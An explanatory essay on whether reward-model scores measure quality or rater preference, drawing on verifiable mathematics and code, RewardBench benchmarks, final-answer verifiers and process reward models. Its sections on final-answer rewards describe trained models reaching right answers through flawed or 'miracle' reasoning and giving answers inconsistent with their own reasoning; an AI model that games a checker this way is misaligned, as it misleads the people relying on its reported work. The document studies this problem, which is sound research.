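# Do verifiable mathematics and code show that reward scores measure quality?

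## What a reward score could measure, and the argument from mathematics and code

A reward model assigns a number, the reward score, to a language model's response. Developers use the score to choose between responses, for example by having the language model generate sixteen and keeping the one that scores highest. They also use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model to produce responses that score higher.

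It is less clear what the score measures, and people who build reward models tend to give two answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) write that developers often design reward models to capture human preferences, and in the next sentence that the output is proportional to "(some aspects of) the quality" of a text. Quality, if there is such a thing, is a fact about the text rather than about the people who choose, so people can be wrong about it. Mathematics and code seem to offer a way to settle which of the two a score measures, because a program can check a response regardless of what any rater thinks of it.

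### How comparisons become scores

Raters, often paid workers, see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they think better. Developers then take a language model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and fit it so that the numbers predict the picks. The link between numbers and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things by paired comparison. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the derivation. Each response has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

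P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Only differences in score affect the probabilities here, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the data equally well. A score of 7 therefore does not show that a response is good, or that it is better than a response that scores 5 on another prompt. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of Bradley–Terry scores, because they give a developer no trustworthy threshold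 above which to accept a response. The paper's remedy is to train on additional labels of "good", "normal" and "bad". This anchors the scale to the judgments of whoever assigned the labels, not to anything in the comparisons.

The choices don't have to come from a human, either. Developers can have a program pick the correct response from each pair and fit the same model to its picks, and Lambert points out that the result is still a Bradley–Terry model. But because the program always picks the correct response, and σ reaches 100% only at an infinite difference, training keeps pushing the two scores apart for as long as it runs. The size of the gap then depends more on how long training lasted than on how much better the correct response is.

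Such a program is an outcome verifier, which accepts or rejects a result by comparing a final answer with a reference answer or by running tests on code. It is not trained and gives no partial scores. An outcome reward model is trained to imitate the verifier by predicting the probability that a whole response is correct. Usually, the model makes this prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word), and developers train it by copying the response's single correct-or-incorrect label onto all its tokens. The labels therefore don't reflect reasoning mistakes that leave the final answer correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution separately, and its training needs a label for every step, typically −1 for wrong, 0 for neutral and +1 for right.

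### Two readings of the same number

On the preference reading, a reward score describes what a group of raters tends to choose. On the quality reading, it estimates how good the response is. Suppose every rater is fooled into picking an elegant proof with a gap over a clumsy proof without one, and a reward model gives the elegant proof the higher score. That score is accurate on the preference reading, but on the quality reading both the score and the raters are wrong.

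The philosopher Peter Geach argued in the 1956 paper "Good and Evil" that the word "good" works like "small" and not like "red". One can check separately that something is red and that it is a car, but a small elephant is only small for an elephant. In the same way, nothing is simply good. It is a good knife or a good burglar, and one has to know what the thing is, and usually what it is for, before "good" has a definite sense. The quality reading is most believable as a claim about goodness of a kind. A good proof is at least valid, and a good patch (a change to existing code) at least repairs the fault and breaks nothing else. "A good response" is much vaguer, because "response" hardly names a kind at all. Mathematics and code look so attractive as test cases partly because they supply definite kinds, such as proofs and patches.

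Collecting more comparisons would not settle the matter, as a small example shows. Suppose raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with 2 points for being correct and 1 point for polish. A polished correct answer then has 3 points, a plain correct one 2, a polished wrong one 1 and a plain wrong one 0.

| Comparison | Difference in score | How often the first one wins |
|---|---|---|
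| Polished correct against plain wrong | 3 | 95% |
| Plain correct against plain wrong | 2 | 88% |
| Plain correct against polished wrong | 1 | 73% |
| Polished correct against plain correct | 1 | 73% |
| Polished wrong against plain wrong | 1 | 73% |

The plain correct answer beats the polished wrong one 73% of the time. What happened in the other 27%? Perhaps the raters wanted correct answers and nothing else, could not always tell which answer was correct, and took polish as a sign of it. Then the 27% are errors. Or perhaps they could tell perfectly well, and on some occasions liked the polish more. Then the 27% are preferences, and nobody made a mistake. Both stories produce every row of the table, to the last decimal place, so a million further comparisons of the same sort would not separate them. (Nor would the pooled figure reveal whether every rater wavers or whether roughly one rater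 in four always goes for polish.)

Information beyond the raters' choices would help explain why they favor polished answers. An experiment could show raters the verifier's verdict before they choose. If they favored polish because they mistook it for correctness, they should now pick polished and plain correct answers equally often. If they simply like polish, they should still favor the polished ones. But this experiment already relies on a fact about correctness that did not come from the raters, and the argument from mathematics and code starts from such facts.

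### The argument from mathematics and code

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. In mathematics and code there are facts about which responses are correct, and these facts do not depend on what any rater thinks.
2. Benchmarks for reward models, that is, standard tests of them, rank responses by those facts.
3. Some reward models do very well on these benchmarks: they regularly give the correct response the higher score.
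4. So in mathematics and code the score measures quality.
5. The same model produces the same sort of number for essays and advice, so perhaps it measures quality there too.

The argument's first step is hard to dispute, because some answers in mathematics are wrong no matter how many people agree with them. One item in RewardBench 2 asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The three wrong responses call it obtuse, two of them on the grounds that 80° is more than 90°.

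*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models, built from 2,985 prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. A reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher by any margin. The paper holds that when one answer is verifiably better, for factual or clear qualitative reasons, a good reward model should pick it every time. This standard is already stated in terms of the quality reading, since a faithful record of the imaginary raters above would have the worse answer winning 27% of the time.

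The mathematics set has 447 pairs, with questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. In each pair, the chosen response is the reference solution and the rejected one is an attempt by a version of GPT-4. The set includes only problems the model got wrong, so no pair contains two correct answers. The code set has 984 pairs, each with a working solution and a buggy one, covering 164 programming problems in each of six languages (C++, Go, JavaScript, Java, Python and Rust).

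The code half is better evidence than the mathematics half. The two versions in a code pair often differ by only a token or two, so a reward model can hardly succeed by responding to style or length. Each mathematics pair compares a reference solution with a machine-written one, and a reward model could do well by telling the two writing styles apart. Lambert and colleagues warn that formats in the reasoning part of their benchmark may carry spurious cues of this sort.

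RewardBench 2 has no code section. Its 183 mathematics items start from questions people had asked chatbots, ranging from school geometry to university calculus and chemistry. Malik and colleagues had eight language models answer each question five times, took the most common final answer as the reference, and used a small language model to mark which responses matched it. Because automatic matching can fail on rounding, units and long answers, they also checked every item by hand. Each item contains one correct response and three incorrect ones, so blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two responses. The benchmark ranks responses by correctness, which does not depend on raters, but people and models first had to determine which answers were correct.

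This way of testing has become common. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists other tests of this kind, including AceMath-RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can find the correct solution among several candidates. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses both RewardBench and its successor.

Reward models can do well on mathematics and code. Their accuracy on these subjects in RewardBench ranged from 35%, well below chance, to 97%. On older test sets that record only human preferences, Lambert and colleagues note, accuracy tends to stall between 60% and 70% because the raters disagree with one another. That limit doesn't apply when there is a correct answer. On the harder mathematics in RewardBench 2, the reward model with the best overall average reached 77.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that the researchers prompted to act as judge, reached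 89.8%.

### What high accuracy leaves undecided

All of these numbers are compatible with the view that reward scores measure only preference. Raters mostly like correct answers, so a reward model that has learned what raters like will mostly rank correct answers first and do well on the benchmark. Pairs on which raters choose the wrong answer would help show whether the scores measure quality or preference, but neither benchmark records what ordinary raters would have chosen on its mathematics and code pairs.

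The published tables offer conflicting hints. Lambert and colleagues also tested chat models whose score is implicit, meaning that it depends on how far preference training raised the probability of a response. One of these, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, got 90.4% on mathematics and code but only 42.9% on the older sets of human preferences, where chance would give 50%. So a score can follow correctness while disagreeing with particular raters more often than not. It may still agree with other raters, since the model's developers trained it on different data. Malik and colleagues compared 17 reward models across several benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.89 between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and agreement with human preferences. That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because it owes much to two poor models that agree with human preferences 50.9% and 36.2% of the time. The other 15 all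 fall between 59.5% and 63.5%.

The imaginary raters give 2 points for correctness and 1 for polish. Their scores would get 100% on the mathematics and code in RewardBench, because every correct answer has at least 2 points and every wrong one has at most 1. A score that ignored polish would also get 100%. Benchmark accuracy can therefore reveal when a score rewards polish more than correctness, but not when it rewards polish slightly less.

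One part of RewardBench 2, called Ties, could in principle do better. It consists of 102 items, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that each have several equally correct answers. Malik and colleagues want every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers to be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If the gap is measured from the lowest correct score to the highest incorrect one, the imaginary raters' scores fail because the gap and the spread are both 1. The score unaffected by polish passes, with a gap of 2 and no spread.

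But the test works only if the correct answers are equally good. Nobody would dispute that for "red" and "green", but whether two valid proofs of the same theorem are equally good is the point at issue. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves these items out because its judges pick a single best response.

### How little a pass/fail verdict fixes

All this reflects a limit that does not depend on how well the benchmarks were built. A pass/fail verifier ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, but it does not rank the responses within either group. Eight responses, four correct and four incorrect, can be arranged from best to worst, without ties, in 8! = 40,320 ways. An arrangement agrees with the verifier if the four correct responses fill the top four places, in any order, and the four incorrect ones fill the bottom four, in any order. There are 4! · 4! = 576 such arrangements. The verifier therefore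 rules out 69 of every 70 arrangements but gives no information about which of the remaining 576 is right.

| Responses | Possible orderings | Orderings that agree with the verifier | Pairs it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 1 incorrect | 2 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 1 correct, 3 incorrect | 24 | 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 4 correct, 4 incorrect | 40,320 | 576 | 16 of 28 |
| 8 correct | 40,320 | 40,320 | 0 of 28 |

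The top row is the design of RewardBench, and it is the only row in which the verifier determines the whole ranking. A benchmark made of such pairs therefore doesn't show that a verifier can leave responses unranked. The bottom row shows what happens when a language model becomes good at a task and all its responses pass. The verifier can't rank them, but a reward model still assigns eight scores, generally all different. Anyone who uses those scores to select responses or train a model relies on a ranking that no verifier has checked.

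Knowing the right answer may not settle which of two wrong answers is closer to it. Some evidence for this comes from 3D reconstruction, a field far from mathematics. In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction*, Langerman, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed 18 people, 11 of them professional 3D modellers, pairs of computer-made wireframe models of buildings. The correct wireframe was overlaid on each model, and the raters were asked which model was closer to it. They were careful, choosing correctly 98.3% of the time on pairs with an obvious answer. On the full set, however, they fell into two camps, one giving more weight to correct corners and the other to correct edges. The split disappears when only the pairs on which raters declared a winner are counted, so part of it concerns when to call a draw. Even so, the raters did not all judge closeness to the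 same correct model in quite the same way.

### Where the argument can fail

Correctness may not be all there is to quality. If it is, the 576 orderings are not a real problem, because the four correct responses are tied and any difference between their scores is noise. That position is consistent, but the benchmark builders do not apply it to every task. RewardBench 2 has a section on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", where a program can check whether a response follows the instruction. Malik and colleagues found it unclear whether a poor response that follows the instruction is better than an excellent one that does not. They therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same language model, to keep the rest of the quality roughly level, and dropped the constraints that most damaged the writing. So even with a program to check responses, they did not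 treat passing the check as all that makes a response good. Whether the same is true of proofs and patches depends on what one expects of a good proof or patch beyond correctness.

A program checks answers mechanically, but the standard it applies may itself be in dispute, whether that standard is a reference answer, a set of tests or a majority vote among models. The program may also pass a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which studies reward models that write a critique of two responses before naming the better one. Developers commonly train these models with "verifiable rewards", as they would for mathematics, except that the reference answer is a human rater's choice. The check is exact, but it establishes only agreement with that choice. Wang and colleagues found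 that even in leading models, 20–30% of the verdicts that matched the rater's choice came with a flawed critique, while on mathematics problems correct answers with flawed reasoning were rare. They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, since a model can guess the better of two responses far more easily than the solution to an equation. A "verifiable" reward can therefore still depend on a rater's judgment, so one has to ask who set the standard and whether people who know the field would accept it.

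Finally, the result may not carry over to other fields. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 90.4% on mathematics and code but only 53.6% on the ordinary chat section of the same benchmark, where guessing gives 50%. Transfer between closely related fields looks better. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of sixteen responses on a range of tasks, and a model's accuracy on the mathematics items predicted especially well how good its picks were in mathematics and coding. But accuracy on verified pairs does not guarantee that a reward model will be useful for general training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models of that time, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF.

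An essay or a piece of advice usually has no verifier to compare the score with. Someone who extends the conclusion from mathematics to these cases has to assume that the reward model does the same thing in both, but a model that has learned to spot a faulty line of code may not have learned anything about advice.

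## Final-answer checking in mathematics: right answers from wrong reasoning

Most outcome verifiers for mathematics check only the final answer, not the reasoning. They score it 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Developers use this score as the reward in reinforcement learning, without human ratings, and call this training on verifiable rewards.

### How the comparison works and where it errs

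The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which documents the training of an openly released reasoning model, lists the steps of a working checker:

1. It extracts the answer that comes after the reasoning.
2. It passes this answer to Math-Verify, an open-source library, which converts it to a standard form.
3. If the result is identical to the reference answer, the checker returns "correct".
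4. If not, it calls a second Math-Verify function, which tests whether the two expressions are mathematically equal.

If the reference answer is 1/2, a checker should also accept 2/4 and 0.5. The Skywork developers examined a sample of problems by hand and chose Math-Verify because two other checkers more often accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Math-Verify can still fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers.

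*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such comparisons go wrong. The benchmark pairs each of 1,000 questions with one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people checked every label. Guessing would score 50%. Math-Verify scored 83.6% on numerical answers and 72.0% on algebraic expressions. Language models prompted to make the comparison did better, and the best, Qwen3-32B, scored 97.6% and 94.0%. The models' remaining errors were often elementary, such as rejecting a correct list of values because it was in a different order from the reference, or a correct formula because it wasn't simplified.

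When Yan and colleagues withheld the reference answer, Qwen3-32B's accuracy across all answer types fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. They also assembled 1,000 harder cases, on which five strong models had split three to two. No model scored above 72.6% on them. Since 709 of the 1,000 responses were wrong, a program that rejected every response would have scored 70.9%.

These errors don't weaken the argument from mathematics and code, because everyone agrees that the order of an equation's solutions is irrelevant, and a better program would ignore it. But even a program that compared answers perfectly would accept false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Researchers have known about false positives since they began training on final answers.

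### Early evidence from grade-school problems

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained an outcome reward model on the labels. For each new problem, they generated 100 solutions and kept the one with the highest score. This improved accuracy about as much as making the language model 30 times larger.

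Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some of the solutions labelled correct are false positives. Two of their results also cast doubt on how well the reward model's score measured correctness. A small reward model worked well on the solutions of a much larger language model, which suggested to them that it relied on fairly coarse cues. Results also got worse when the reward model chose from more than 400 solutions, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model overrates.

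In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured errors in reasoning separately from errors in final answers. Final-answer error is the share of problems that the model answers incorrectly. Among solutions with a correct final answer, reasoning error is the share that contain at least one major mistake. Annotators looked for steps that contained an incorrect statement or that one would have to undo to reach the solution.

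One study compared two ways of training the same language model. With outcome supervision, the model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. With process supervision, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

| Supervision | Final-answer error | Reasoning error among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | 22.3% | 11.4% |

A final-answer verifier scores the two models almost the same, although flawed reasoning is much more common in one. The second column is less precise than it looks, because Uesato and colleagues had people mark 200 solutions per model and the annotators often disagreed. For the outcome-trained model, the error is 7.9% if both annotators must object to a solution and 31.7% if one objection is enough. For the other model, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the ranges overlap.

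In one example from the paper, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the problem is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly works out that he uses 6 masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. Both calculations are correct, but the sentence connecting them makes no sense.

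Uesato and colleagues also trained outcome reward models on final-answer labels, as Cobbe and colleagues had done. To their surprise, the scores matched people's judgments of individual steps 85% of the time but matched the final-answer labels used in training only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used the scores to choose among the process-trained model's solutions, reasoning error fell from 11.4% to 4.4%.

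This is good evidence that reward scores measure quality, because the scores tracked the soundness of steps that no one had labelled for the reward model. But Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the subject. In simple arithmetic, a bad step rarely leads to the right answer, so final-answer labels carry a lot of information about the steps. They carry less in competition mathematics, where bad reasoning leads to the right answer fairly often.

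### How a bad argument reaches the right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model they had trained on final-answer rewards. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training examined its solutions to problems from four sets, mostly competition problems, and sorted the false positives, where wrong reasoning led to a right answer, into six types.

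| Type of false positive | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and declaring a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing down the right answer after a muddled derivation that does not lead to it | 21 |
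| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | Getting x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

The total is 131. Some of the coincidences are elaborate. In one problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started.

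One round takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and another round takes it back to (x, y). Since every second round cancels the one before, six rounds change nothing and the point started at (−7, −1). The model trained on final answers did not notice this. It undid the movements one at a time, in the correct order, but counted each movement as a whole round:

(−7, −1) → (7, −1) → (7, −3) → (7, 3) → (−7, 3) → (−7, 1) → (−7, −1)

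After these six movements, the model had undone only two rounds, so the point it reported as the start was actually the position after four rounds. The answer was still right because any even number of rounds returns to the starting point. Asking about three, nine or twelve rounds would not have exposed the mistake either. The method undoes only a third of the rounds, and when the total is a multiple of three, the number left is always even. With five rounds, the model would have answered (−7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

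Mang and colleagues suspect that miracle steps have a different explanation, which is that the model memorized some of the answers during its original training. They asked the model for only the final answer, without any working, and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other false positives. Many of these answers are formulas or whole numbers up to 999, so blind guessing is unlikely to explain the result. They note, however, that the evidence for memorization is only a correlation.

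Larger models made such errors too. On 32 problems where every right answer from the small model had been a false positive, the annotators found flawed reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are not typical, because the researchers chose problems that had produced false positives. o4-mini wrote so tersely that the annotators sometimes struggled to tell whether its reasoning was sound.

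### How many accepted solutions are flawed

Flawed solutions can make up a large share of the solutions a verifier accepts, even if few flawed solutions reach the right answer. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions are sound, and a fifth of the other 60 reach the right answer anyway. The verifier accepts 40 + 12 = 52 solutions, of which 12, or 23%, are flawed.

Let s be the share of solutions that are sound and g the share of flawed solutions that reach the right answer. If every sound solution passes, the share of accepted solutions that are flawed is (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g).

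| Sound solutions | Flawed solutions that reach the right answer | Accepted solutions | Flawed share of accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 84% | 5% |
| 40% | 20% | 52% | 23% |
| 40% | 5% | 43% | 7% |
| 10% | 20% | 28% | 64% |

The same verifier can therefore be fairly reliable on easy problems, while most of the solutions it accepts on hard ones are flawed. In the sample Mang and colleagues used to test an automatic judge, people found flawed reasoning in 152 (38%) of the 403 right answers from the model trained on final answers.

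*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verifiers notice such solutions, using a benchmark of 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. Eighteen annotators with training in these fields judged whether each final answer was right and whether sound reasoning led to it. The paper reports that 16.98% of all responses, right and wrong, were "lucky guesses", with a right answer and a flawed derivation. This figure seems to describe the benchmark itself, since the paper's detection rates fit a set of 429 lucky guesses, about 17% of the items. The benchmark contains only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave conflicting verdicts over eight attempts, so lucky guesses may be more or less common among ordinary solutions.

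The verifiers missed most of them. Of the eight models whose detection rates Wang and colleagues list, the best, GPT-OSS-120B, caught 45.9%. That figure may understate its ability, because the items had been selected for its indecision about them. CompassVerifier, built mainly to compare final answers, caught 4.7%.

In a simple example from the paper, a model asked for the area of a circle with radius 2 uses 2πr, the formula for the circumference, and answers "4pi". The two formulas give the same number at that radius, so a checker that only compares answers accepts the solution. A rule-based checker rejects it, but only because it does not recognize "4pi" as 4π. That rejection still counts as a success on the benchmark's main measure, which is whether a verifier correctly accepts or rejects the whole solution.

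### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Mang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by changing the reward. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking rubric for each mathematics problem, then trained a small reward model to mark solutions by the rubric. They used its mark as the reward in place of 0 or 1. The marks follow soundness to some extent. False positives make up 98.2% of solutions that score 0 and 17.6% of those that score 10.

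Training on these rubric marks appears to help a lot. On AIME 2024, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the researchers gave each model 1,024 attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt had the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. Models trained with final-answer rewards solved 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for those trained with rubric rewards. Across the four problem sets, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more room for mistakes.

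For these results, Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the reward model's training examples and judged the final solutions, and the error counts leave out solutions to which it had given full marks. Human judgments show a much smaller improvement than the drop in miracle steps suggests. When people judged a sample, they found flaws in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 right answers (33%), compared with 38% for the model trained on final answers.

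Wang and colleagues used a simpler reward, which is 1 only if the final answer is right and GPT-OSS-120B judges the reasoning sound. Qwen3-14B trained with this reward averaged 47.1% accuracy on seven tests, compared with 43.2% when trained on final answers alone. Its accuracy was higher on AIME 2024 (37.1% compared with 28.9%) but lower on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge (31.6% compared with 41.3%). All these tests score only the final answer, so withholding reward from right answers with unsound reasoning mostly led to more right answers.

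*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called verifiable process supervision to check a model's reasoning without a judge. The method first trains the model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program can pick out individual claims and check each one. Most of the experiments concern chess, where a strong chess program can supply the correct evaluations. Rewarding only good moves raised one model's accuracy from 21.5% to 54.1%, but the share of positions in which it chose the move that its own analysis rated highest fell from 97.8% to 31.2%.

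They repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a very small model.

| Training | Right final answers | Correct calculations in the steps | Final answer matches the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| The same, then final-answer rewards | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| The same, then rewards for answers and checked claims | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

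According to the paper's abstract, final-answer rewards made the calculations worse, but in this table the calculations improve slightly. The model's final answers became less consistent with its reasoning, and in nearly four solutions out of ten it gave a different answer from the one its reasoning had reached. The models in the last two rows get almost exactly the same share of final answers right, so a final-answer verifier cannot show that one of them reasons far more reliably.

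### Whether better checking solves the problem

Defenders of the argument from mathematics and code can reply that false positives are only noise. On this view, correctness is a fact that the verifier measures imperfectly, so the remedy is a better verifier.

This reply has considerable merit. The model that counted movements as rounds was wrong, whatever a rater's taste. There are also better ways to check solutions. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with people's and found that Gemini missed only 9 of 304 flawed solutions, though it also rejected 93 of 555 sound ones. At those error rates, Gemini would reduce the 52 accepted solutions in the earlier example to about 33 sound ones and, on average, 0.4 flawed ones. The flawed share would fall from 23% to about 1%, but a sixth of the sound solutions would be lost.

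False positives don't average out like random noise, because training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, including shortcuts. The evidence for this in mathematics is still thin. When Uesato and colleagues gave their process-trained model further training on final answers, its final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2% while its reasoning error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, though the rise was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues found a much larger decline in the match between reasoning and answer, but their result comes from one small model. If the pattern holds, false positives are a bias that training can make worse.

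A bias can also be corrected, so a modified version of the reply still holds. But the correction changes what the checker compares a solution with. A final-answer verifier needs only a reference answer, often a single number, while a checker of reasoning needs a standard for what a sound solution must contain. That standard has to be supplied, whether by Gemini with its rubrics or by annotators with instructions.

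The distinction between a right answer and sound reasoning also affects the benchmarks that seemed to show that reward scores measure quality. RewardBench 2 labels responses to its mathematics items by their final answers. Suppose one response reaches the right answer by luck and another reasons carefully but slips in the last line. A reward model that prefers the second gets the item wrong, even if the second is better mathematics.

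### Soundness as a second kind of correctness

Geach's point about "good" applies here because an answer and a solution are different kinds of thing. 1/4 is a perfectly good answer to "simplify 16/64", however the model found it. Uesato and colleagues accept this for some uses, saying that final-answer error is a fairly complete measure of performance when people can quickly check a result. But a student who wants to learn how to simplify fractions needs a good solution, and cancelling the sixes is not one, because the same trick turns 26/63, which is about 0.41, into 2/3. Whether the trick is valid is a matter of fact, so raters could be wrong about it. In cases like this, sound reasoning is a second kind of correctness, and the quality reading can easily include it.

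Omissions are harder to classify. The largest group of false positives in the taxonomy is solutions that neglect a precondition, for example by dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. If x is 2, everything the solution states may still be true. Whether the omission is a flaw depends on how much the solution should spell out, which may differ between a textbook, an exam and a note to a colleague.

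Researchers apply different standards when grading reasoning. On PRIME, Wang and colleagues instruct language models to presume that reasoning is correct unless it contains a fundamental error, and to count a solution with no working at all as correct by default. The models must also judge separately whether the response is "perfect". A response with missing steps, irrelevant material or an unsimplified fraction is not, but the benchmark's accuracy figures ignore this verdict. The sample rubric that Mang and colleagues gave Gemini is more demanding. For a proof that four points form a square, it gives one of the ten marks for stating the goal and the strategy, and it also rewards an explicit concluding sentence, so a valid proof without these could lose marks. These criteria are reasonable, but they concern how well a solution is explained rather than whether it is correct.

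Even clear errors differ in importance. The rubric-trained model also solved the problem about the moving point. It correctly derived the starting point, (−7, −1), from the fact that two rounds cancel out, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary check. Mang and colleagues present this as a minor mistake in an otherwise coherent argument, but under their taxonomy the solution is still a false positive, like the one with the miscounted rounds. A pass/fail verdict on the reasoning would therefore group a complete argument with a solution that reached its answer by accident. To rank them, a marker has to identify where each error occurs and how much of the argument depends on it.

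## ProcessBench: expert judgements of where a solution goes wrong

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution, so it should be able to show where the reasoning fails. Training one requires a label for each step, which a reference answer doesn't supply. Some developers pay people to judge the steps. Others have a language model finish the solution from each step and count how often it reaches the correct answer. The two methods measure different things, although their scores look the same.

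### Labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, introduced PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of about 800,000 step labels. The labels cover 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, all written by a version of GPT-4. Labellers saw the right final answer but no worked solution, and they chose between three labels:

- Neutral, if the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify.
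- Positive, if the step meets these conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Negative, in every other case.

A correct step can therefore get a negative label if a reader can't easily check it, for example because it compresses half a page of algebra into one line. That makes the label partly a judgement of legibility, which is how easily a given reader can follow and check a solution. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs to subjects outside mathematics, similarly counts a step as bad if checking it takes extensive effort, such as detailed calculations or consulting an obscure reference.

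Before starting on the main dataset, labellers had to match the researchers' own judgements at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

A PRM trained on these labels predicts the probability that each step is correct, and Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 97% each give a score of about 0.74, and twenty give about 0.54, so splitting the same argument into more steps can lower its score without adding a mistake. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias against long solutions.

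In a test on 500 new problems, the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. It picked one with the right final answer 78.2% of the time when neutral steps counted as correct, and 77.4% when they counted as wrong. How neutral steps are treated evidently matters little for finding right answers. It could still matter a lot for the quality of the reasoning, which this test does not measure.

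Some of the PRM's mistakes are beyond dispute. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of five different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a step that counts one favourable exchange per colour, which gives 5 out of 30, or 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either one, so the correct count is 10 out of 30, or 1/3.

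### Labels from continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) label solution steps without human annotators. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure this, they have a language model finish the solution from that step several times and compare the final answers with the reference. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does, and 0 otherwise.

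Suppose a step contains a mistake, but six of eight continuations correct it or work around it and reach the right answer. The step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. If a step is correct but the problem is so difficult that all eight continuations fail, both labels are 0.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels from eight continuations. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

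| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Average soft label | Chance of hard label 1, four continuations | Chance of hard label 1, eight continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 34% | 57% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 68% | 90% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

If a model recovers from a mistaken step in only one of four attempts on average, at least one of eight continuations will still reach the right answer 90% of the time, and the step will be labelled correct. Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels from four continuations were right for 86% of them. Using more continuations made the labels less accurate, apparently because of such false positives.

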